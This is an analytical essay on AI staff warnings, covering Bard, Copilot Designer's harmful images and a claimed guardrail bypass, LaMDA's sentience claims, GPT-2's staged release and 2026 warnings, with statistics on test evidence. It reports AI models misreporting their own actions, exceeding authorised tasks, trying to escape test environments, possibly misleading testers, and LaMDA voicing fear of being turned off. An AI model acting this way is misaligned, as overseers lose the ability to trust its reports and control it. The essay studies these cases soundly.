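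This case depends on the experiment staying small, but Google kept calling Bard an experiment while offering it to more and more people. The label would have been more convincing if Google had set a limit on the number of users or weeks, after which the product needed a full review. In an account of its safety work, Google (2026) says that its AI launches undergo expert reviews. Bard had an expert review too, so the important question is what happens when the experts recommend against a launch.

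### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft's Copilot Designer uses OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model to make images from written prompts. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, worked on AI products for retail customers, according to Arab News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Microsoft had dedicated red teams, but Jones tested the image generator on his own initiative. He was not safety staff in the usual sense, although he was doing similar work.

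Jones reported two problems. Around the beginning of December 2023, he found a vulnerability that he said let him bypass some of DALL·E 3's guardrails. Over the next three months, he found that Copilot Designer could produce harmful images in response to ordinary requests. Some of the images sexualised women when the prompt had nothing to do with sex. Others showed violence, underage drinking or teenagers with guns, or involved political bias, conspiracy theories or the misuse of trademarks. He sent Microsoft's board more than 200 examples.

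OpenAI already knew about the sexualised images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published before Jones began his tests, acknowledges that innocent prompts could produce them, especially images of women. OpenAI had added software that detects such an image and has the model try again, steering away from similar content. The company reported that the rate of such images then fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke them.

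That figure may not have applied to Microsoft's product. In ChatGPT, another model rewrites the user's request before DALL·E 3 receives it, and OpenAI warned that safeguards could differ depending on how users reached the model. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, OpenAI could have tested its own product properly while Microsoft's customers remained exposed to those problems.

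Jones's attempts to get the companies to act took him steadily further from his own managers. The dates come from *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to the board with its attachments, and from his statements to GeekWire, a technology news site:

1. On 1 December 2023 he reported the vulnerability to his leadership team, who told him to file it in Microsoft's security incident system as well. The system's staff closed the case the same day because it did not seem to threaten the company's network or user accounts, and suggested that he tell OpenAI.
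2. On 9 December he sent the details to OpenAI through its website. He says he got no answer.
3. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal, and he deleted it.
4. On 30 January 2024 he wrote to Washington state's two US senators, a congressman and the state's attorney general. He later met staff of the Senate's commerce committee.
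5. On 14 February he posted a call inside Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily. It received more than 70,000 views.
6. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, and to a committee of Microsoft's board.

Jones also reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He complained to the board that the office's email address went to five people, that he received no tracking number, and that he knew of no system for following a report until it was resolved. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward such reports to the product team. Most of this account comes from Jones alone, but the reply he quotes from the security system supports him, because its staff had assessed a complaint about harmful images as if it were a possible break-in.

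### The companies' replies

Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated the vulnerability and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. Microsoft added that it had advised him to use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones replied by quoting the closed case. Microsoft later said that one of its senior product leaders had also passed his report to OpenAI.

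The dispute about the vulnerability remains open. Jones sensibly left the technique out of his public letters, so readers cannot check it. He claimed to have bypassed some of the filters, and the companies may have meant that later filters would still have caught the images. But he also said he had used the vulnerability to create disturbing, violent images, so the two sides may disagree about more than wording.

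The companies' January denials concerned the vulnerability, not his March complaint that ordinary prompts could produce harmful images. Microsoft's next steps suggest that it took that complaint seriously.

Jones never learned whether Microsoft had given his LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's board, and he asked Microsoft's directors to investigate whether the legal department had interfered with that board's work. The department may have had a legitimate reason to object to an employee publicly attacking a partner's product, but Jones says it never gave him one. He told GeekWire he would seek whistleblower protection if he needed it.

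### What Microsoft changed

By 8 March, two days after Jones's last letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts that reportedly produced offensive images, including "pro choice". The tool also blocked requests for images of teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which relays a CNBC report, says the tool could still produce violent car-crash scenes and images with copyright problems. According to Neowin, Microsoft said it was "putting additional controls in place".

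Blocking a phrase is quick but does little to change the model's underlying tendencies. OpenAI had already noted that people could ask for "red liquid" to get pictures of blood. The block on "pro choice" also affects people with a legitimate reason to use the phrase, such as someone designing a campaign poster. Microsoft had done the same in November 2023, when it blocked certain terms in its Bing image generator after users made images that infringed Disney's copyright, according to OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023).

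Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He told the FTC that Microsoft had done none of these things. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to say more, and neither the regulator nor Microsoft's board seems to have published any findings since.

### How an override differs from a miss

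Google's reviewers formally recorded their objection to Bard, and their director then edited it. Jones struggled to get his objection into Microsoft's records at all. The security staff closed his first report within hours, and he had no way to track the others. The best official evidence for his complaint about sexualised images was in OpenAI's published system card, which anyone at Microsoft could have read.

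The two companies also differed in whether anyone had to overrule a warning. At Google, Gennai could change the reviewers' document, and senior leaders could approve the launch over the reviewers' objections. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had told its ethics staff not to try to stop AI products. Nobody at Microsoft had to overrule Jones, because he had no part in approving Copilot Designer, and the product's managers could leave it on sale. That makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, since there may never have been a decision that could be traced to a particular person.

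If Google's account is right, internal objections were enough to make it limit Bard's release. At Microsoft, the clearest changes followed outside attention. In January 2024, after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, the company strengthened its safeguards "out of extreme caution". The news site 404 Media had reported that the group behind the images commonly used Microsoft's tool, among others, though it was unclear which tool had made them. The March changes came within two days of Jones's letters to the FTC and the board. Microsoft says that it adjusts its filters continuously, so some of this work may already have been under way, but several of the new blocks matched his examples so closely that it was probably not a coincidence.

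Overriding reviewers can be justified, because they may be wrong and it isn't their job to weigh every benefit of a product. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for speed in an internal email in March 2023, calling it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". His argument is fair when the flaw is dull poems, but poor when it is bad advice on landing a plane, because correcting the answer later would not undo a crash.

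Even if launching Bard was the right decision, Gennai could have left the reviewers' recommendation in the document and added her disagreement beneath it. Senior leaders could still have launched Bard, but they would have had the reviewers' advice when they decided.

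## Alarms that the evidence did not bear out: LaMDA and GPT-2

The year before Google launched Bard, Jen Gennai helped review another warning from inside the company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had concluded that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings and experiences. Like the OpenAI testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o, he based his view on long conversations with the model. Almost every expert who commented thought he was wrong.

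### From a bias test to a claim of sentience

In 2021, while Google was assessing whether LaMDA was safe enough for public products, its safety team borrowed Lemoine from outside the team that built the chatbot to look for bias, he told Futurism in 2023. He put LaMDA through many conversations and activities and reported anything prejudiced to the developers so that they could retrain the model. Some of his questions were about religion, and he continued with these out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022).

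In April 2022 he shared a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), with Google's top executives. It consists mostly of an interview that he and a colleague conducted with the chatbot. LaMDA wrote that it felt joy and sadness, meditated every day and had a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine did not declare LaMDA sentient in the memo, but wrote that nobody could answer the question definitively yet and asked Google to investigate.

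Lemoine and his colleague compiled the interview from nine conversations they had with LaMDA over two days. They shortened the conversations, changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions. They disclosed all this, marked the reworded questions, linked to the full transcripts and told colleagues where to find the logs. This made the memo easier to check than most of the warnings in the other cases.

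Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, reports that Gennai and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, looked into Lemoine's claim and rejected it. Google said that its reviewers, who included ethicists and technologists, had told Lemoine that the evidence did not support it. The company added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Lemoine says one vice president laughed at him. He also says the personnel department asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently, Deccan Herald reported.

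Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaching its confidentiality policy. The day before, he had given a US senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Google also objected that he had tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*). Lemoine replied that he had only introduced them and that the chatbot had hired the lawyer itself (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

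Blake Lemoine was already on leave when he posted the interview on 11 June, although some news stories said that Google suspended him for publishing it. Google dismissed him in July, calling his claim "wholly unfounded" and saying that he had persistently broken its employment and data security rules, according to CNN (2022). In its full statement, quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, Google said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, but it did not say that any of them had considered sentience.

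### Lemoine's argument

The memo gave three reasons for taking the idea seriously. LaMDA used language creatively, for example to interpret a Zen riddle and write a fable about itself. It also claimed to have emotions, and it described an inner life of worries, memories and reflection.

Lemoine later told Ruggiero (2023), in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, that he knew he might be seeing what he wanted to see, so he spent months trying to prove himself wrong. He ran experiments meant to show that LaMDA's emotional talk was play-acting, that it had no coherent personality, or that it could not reason in complex ways. He said that none of them refuted his belief.

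A failed attempt to refute a belief supports it only if the attempt could have succeeded. LaMDA could have passed the tests for complex reasoning and a coherent personality without having any experiences, because neither is the same as feeling. The memo also reported that LaMDA's personality could vary from one conversation to the next, and raised the possibility that each personality might be separately sentient. A sceptic might instead take the variation as a sign that no single mind was producing the words.

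He also gave the claim a religious basis, having concluded that LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", according to Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022). A religious conviction may be sincere and even correct, but a company's technical review can do little to test it.

### Why the transcript is weak evidence

The main objection is that LaMDA would have talked like a person with feelings whether or not it had any. Its developers trained it on human dialogue to predict what comes next in a conversation. People in those dialogues talk about being lonely, fearing death and loving their families, so a good imitation will include such remarks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, compared Lemoine's mistake to seeing a face in the moon.

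LaMDA's claim to fear being turned off is weak evidence that it is sentient, because a chatbot without feelings would be nearly as likely to say the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that LaMDA is sentient at 1% before reading the interview. If a sentient chatbot would claim this fear in 90% of such conversations, and a chatbot without feelings would do so in 85%, then reading the claim should raise that estimate only to about 1.06% (0.009 ÷ 0.8505).

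Parts of the interview look very much like imitation. LaMDA wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, which it did not have. It wrote that it got lonely after days without talking to anyone, and soon after that it did not experience that kind of separation. Lemoine had noticed that it told stories about things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked why, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise.

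Lemoine's questions also encouraged LaMDA's answers. Early in the interview, he wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It replied, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. He told Ruggiero that he had asked open-ended questions. Some were, but the question about sentience was leading as it appears in the memo. He had marked that question as edited, so the original wording may have differed.

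LaMDA answered differently when Nitasha Tiku, the Washington Post reporter who broke the story, asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. He may well be right, but Google explained his own conversations the same way, saying that LaMDA tends to follow the lead of whoever is asking. If its answers reflect what the questioner expects, its claims to be a person are not much better evidence than its denials.

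### What Google could not disprove

These objections remove most of Lemoine's evidence, but they do not prove that LaMDA had no feelings. Google would have needed an accepted test for sentience to prove that, and none existed, as Lemoine's colleague acknowledged to LaMDA during the interview. Lemoine also argued that sentience had no accepted scientific definition, according to Theos (2022), a religious think tank. He was right, but the lack of a definition weakens his case as much as Google's. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* noted that it was unclear what he meant by "sentience", which can refer to just the ability to experience sensations or to a human-like mind with emotions and a wish to survive.

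Google's reviewers could therefore reasonably find the claim unsupported. The company went further, saying that current chatbots "are not sentient" and that there was a lot of evidence against Lemoine's claim, but it did not publish that evidence. Even without a test, the two sides were not equally likely to be right. Lemoine's claim was extraordinary, so he had to supply evidence for it, and his evidence came almost entirely from a system built to imitate people.

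AI companies have since taken the question more seriously but have not agreed on an answer. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, it called Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

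### The warnings that the sentience claim overshadowed

Lemoine raised other concerns that Google could test. Fortune (2022) reported that he said LaMDA held discriminatory views about some races and religions. A colleague could repeat the conversations, count the prejudiced answers and see whether retraining reduced them. Lemoine's assignment was to check for this kind of bias, and he used the same free-form method that led him to believe that LaMDA had a soul.

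He also told Futurism that he had warned Google about users' mental health. According to Lemoine, the developers had trained LaMDA to help people with their needs, and it treated this as an instruction to psychoanalyse them. He thought this was dangerous because distressed people were bound to turn to chatbots that could not handle their problems well. The warning looks perceptive given the harm to ChatGPT users a few years later, but he described it publicly in 2023, after a Belgian man died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot, and nobody has published a record of what he told Google at the time.

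Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced them out in 2020 and 2021, said they had warned Google that people could come to believe systems like LaMDA were sentient. Lemoine's belief is good evidence that they were right. Google could have rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient and still treated his memo as a finding about how LaMDA affects people.

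### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's management raised an alarm about the company's own GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in a plausible style. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model because of the risk of malicious use, and released a much smaller version. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

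Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and of making it harder for outside researchers to study the model. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November. It watched for misuse after each release before making the next one.

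The feared widespread abuse did not occur. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) says that monitoring of public online forums found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Such monitoring could easily miss a competent propagandist, who would have no reason to post about the work.

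The report also gave some support to the original worry. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The model could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but few people seem to have wanted to use it that way. It was still clumsy, and a person could write a fake news story without it.

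OpenAI's defenders say this outcome does not show that the caution was unreasonable. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use such a model, and the company could not take it back once others had downloaded it. A nine-month delay did fairly little harm by comparison. The feared misuse also came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns using its technology.

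This is a good defence of a short delay, but a company could use the same reasoning to justify withholding any model for any length of time. The staged release avoided this problem because each stage gave OpenAI new evidence, and it released larger versions when it found little misuse. The delay also offered limited protection, because two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI did.

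### What makes an alarm checkable

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were specific enough to investigate. The company had named the kinds of misuse it expected, so others could look for them, and finding little misuse was evidence against the fears. Several of the alarms that proved right were also specific enough to check. Anyone could try Shane Jones's ordinary prompts in Copilot Designer, and Meta could repeat the survey that Arturo Béjar relied on. When two OpenAI employees complained that tests were poorly monitored, an engineer could have checked which monitors were running.

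Lemoine's claim did badly on all these points because he did not say clearly what sentience meant, another questioner got the opposite answer from LaMDA, and he explained that answer in a way that protected his belief. Forecasts of human extinction can also be hard to test, since nobody can wait to see whether they come true.

An alarm can be hard to check and still be right. The OpenAI testers who said in April 2025 that a model "felt" slightly off were no more specific than Lemoine, and arguably less so. But their impression was about the model's behaviour, which other people could observe, so someone could have turned it into a test within days. Lemoine's claim was harder to test because it was about an experience that only LaMDA could have had, if it existed at all.

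Lemoine could still have tested his evidence by having colleagues who did not share his belief ask LaMDA the same questions in two versions, one assuming it was sentient and the other assuming it was not. If LaMDA had agreed with both, he would have had to give up the interview as evidence. Google could have run the same test during the months it spent arguing with him and published the result.

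## Staff warnings about unreleased models in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned about models that the public could not use and knew little about. Inc. Russia, a business news site, noted that the companies keep the details of these models secret, so nobody outside can yet judge how serious the danger is. Blake Lemoine's critics, by contrast, could at least read his interview with LaMDA.

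The warnings mixed three kinds of claim. Some described results that staff had seen in tests, such as a model exceeding its permissions. Others were judgements about how a company works, for example that it leaves too little time for safety. The boldest were forecasts, including some of human extinction. Someone who accepts a claim about a test needn't accept the forecast that comes with it, because the two depend on different evidence.

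### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September he announced on X that he was leaving and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

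Coxon mainly complained about how the companies behave. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly. He forecast that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything". He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of staying quiet.

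Coxon worked on training, not safety, so he probably knew more about how fast the models were improving than about how well the safeguards worked. But two people who led safety research at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also mentioned the AI models that had recently broken out of their tests and into real companies, the only part of the discussion that outsiders could already look up.

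Hubinger's and Marks's support deserves some weight because both worked on these problems every day and were criticising their own employer. But it is not fully independent, since people who work together and read the same research can easily make the same mistakes.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, the company's programming tool. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

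GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The improvement and the fault may have a common cause, since a model that learns to push past obstacles may also push past a user's limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to find the right balance and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

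OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back after tests found faults that the researchers thought were serious. The company may have become more cautious since it released the flattering ChatGPT update despite its testers' unease, or it may still trust test results more than impressions. It has not said whether anyone using GPT-6.1 Astra noticed the faults before the tests measured them, so its decision doesn't show which explanation is right.

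Caution was also easier because releasing a model known to ignore its limits would have been hard to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, and because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the company gave up a planned product shortly before its annual developer conference.

OpenAI will still build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model, look for the cause of the faults and reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In a statement on 18 November, the company described the episode as a delay while it brought the model up to its safety standards, Inc. Russia reports. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That does not establish what standard a model must meet before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

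### David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI

On 3 October, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. According to The Indian Express, he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In an interview reproduced in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this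 had worked well for chatbots. He thinks it is no longer good enough for agents that act in the world, because their mistakes can do much more damage.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations and airports, where several layers of protection prevent one person's error from becoming a disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together only once in a million. But an AI agent, unlike a reactor, may look for weaknesses, and a method that gets it past one safeguard may get it past the others. Robinson recognises this problem, and told his interviewer that if models become better at escaping than people are at containing them, safety will depend on the models wanting to do the right thing.

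Robinson could have stayed at OpenAI and argued for changes to its staffing and culture, but he says his team was busy with current projects and had little time for such ambitious changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article based on Business Insider. He concluded that the company also needed outside pressure.

Robinson's critics questioned his motives. He had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Some people have also accused staff who resign publicly of joining a coordinated campaign to encourage government intervention, which those staff deny. A Chinese article about OpenAI on the news site ifeng quotes readers who want anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This is a reasonable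 request, but the disclosure would not show whether Robinson is right about the launches. Owning shares can also discourage former employees from giving a warning, because they may lose money if the public believes them.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra five days earlier, which supports this claim. Robinson could still be right, since a company can catch one bad model and rush the rest.

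### The Axios report of 24 November

In late November Axios published the broadest of the warnings, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to Daily Sabah. Axios's sources said that these models were far more capable than anything on sale and had been difficult, "if not impossible", to control in internal tests. This wording comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control It* (2026), a hostile summary that dismisses such warnings as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

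Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option was to offer the models' abilities through limited scientific, mathematical and business products.

Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one resignation, but their number can overstate the evidence. Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many had seen a model get out of control, how many had heard about it from a colleague, or how many were describing the same test. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But concern inside the companies clearly extended beyond Axios's sources. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter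 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

Outsiders can confirm some of the background. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic said Model 2 was a smaller advance than one it had made earlier in the year, so either the November sources were describing newer models or they rated the progress more highly than the company did.

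In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Axios reported that he had used an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. A correct proof would be strong evidence that the model is capable, but not evidence of whether Anthropic can control it.

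OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this warning, because OpenAI had never released the prototype that did most of the damage. In the quoted replies, neither company disputed the sources' claim that the models are hard to control.

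### Evidence about what happened in tests

Claims about test results should be the easiest to settle, because a company can publish the test, the number of runs and the rate of failure. OpenAI said that deceptive behaviour was more common in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the model before it. That could mean an increase from 1% of runs to 2%, or from 1% to 20%. Publishing both models' scores on the same tests would show how serious the fault was and whether other companies should expect it.

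Anthropic has published a figure of this kind for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If the model faced 100 similar situations, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 78% (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). An outside laboratory with access to the model could repeat the test to check the figure.

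The claims in the Axios report are further from this standard. Independent testers would need access to the same unreleased models and to the records of the tests in which control failed to check them. If the records showed that every safeguard had held, the sources would have been wrong or describing a different test. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. A hearing would be most useful if Congress also obtained the records, because otherwise it would only identify the people making the claims.

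Robinson and several of Axios's sources also worry that highly capable models may mislead the people who test them. If they are right, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A company could measure how good its testers are by having one team train a known fault into a model and recording how often a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, finds it. If the second team's success rate fell with each new model, that would support the staff's concern.

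Critics suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention. That is a poor explanation in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers would be impressed by a model that gives false accounts of its own work.

### Evidence about how the companies work

Robinson's judgement that OpenAI is careless could be checked against the records of the 12 launches he worked on, especially how many days the safety staff had, how often they asked for more time and what the executives replied. If the staff usually got the time they wanted, his case would be much weaker. The records would not settle how much care is enough, because that depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by stating in advance what rate of serious incidents it considers tolerable.

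Marks stated that senior employees are the most concerned. This seems to conflict with what several employees told Axios, that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers rather than executives. An anonymous survey could test both claims.

In public, the executives often say much the same things as the staff who criticise them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" for the whole industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well the companies understand their models. Sam Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep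 expanding at full speed for much longer.

The companies' actions are better evidence of their priorities than their leaders' writing. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, but Nolan reports that on 28 August it also began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Both companies had financial reasons to keep going, as each was preparing to sell shares to the public. A fair test of the claim that they put profit first would require a case where safety staff asked for a delay that would clearly cost money, and a record of what the company decided.

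Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects a managed slowdown. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He also pointed out that companies may already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use for training, so it would lose business if they slowed down. But his remark raises a fair question about why executives who describe their own work as dangerous continue with it.

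### Evidence for and against the forecasts

Critics object that extinction estimates are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* makes this point about Coxon and Geoffrey Irving. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK government's AI safety institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause human extinction at about 50%.

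The objection is largely correct. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if it survives, that will be only weak evidence against an estimate as low as 10%. Suppose someone finds two experts equally credible, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, that person should be only about 53% confident in the second expert (0.999 ÷ 1.899). Even if the first expert had said 50%, confidence in the second would rise only to about 67%.

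Surveys do not solve the problem. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Estimates that depend this much on wording are at best rough expressions of concern.

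The critics' objection doesn't show that the risk is low, because it counts equally against a confident estimate of zero. People also have to make decisions about dangers whose probability they cannot measure. But staff who want others to act on their forecasts would do better to add predictions that could be proved wrong within a few years. Robinson has come closer to doing so than Coxon. He expects AI systems to become able to attack power and water supplies on their own, and he thinks a real loss of control is still "a little ways out". Investigators could establish whether an agent had attacked a water company without instructions. If models became more capable for several years and no such attack occurred, that would be evidence against his forecast, unless better security was the reason.

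The forecast by insiders who believe the companies can fix the problem may be the first that anyone can check. OpenAI plans to retrain the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If the next version stays within its permissions and is still as good at long tasks, the optimists will have some support. If it behaves well only because it is less capable, or if the same faults return in a more capable model, the case for stopping will look stronger. Outside testers should compare the two versions using tests that OpenAI has not used in training.

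## What staff can see that tests miss, and how often they are right

Suppose OpenAI retrains GPT-6.1 Astra, tests 1,000 times whether the new version exceeds its permissions, and never sees it do so. The result would be encouraging, but the model could still fail in use. Staff sometimes notice failures that such a test misses, but they also raise concerns about models that turn out to be fine.

### How much a clean result proves

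Let p be the chance that the model fails any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

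If testers run 1,000 trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. The rate may be far lower, but 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation is also optimistic, because test questions are rarely independent. If the testers produced their 1,000 trials by rewording 50 basic questions, and the model treats every version of a question alike, they have in effect run only 50 trials, and the limit is about 6%. The limit also applies only to the kind of input tested. Results from a thousand single questions in English are a poor guide to how a model behaves 40 messages into a conversation in Portuguese.

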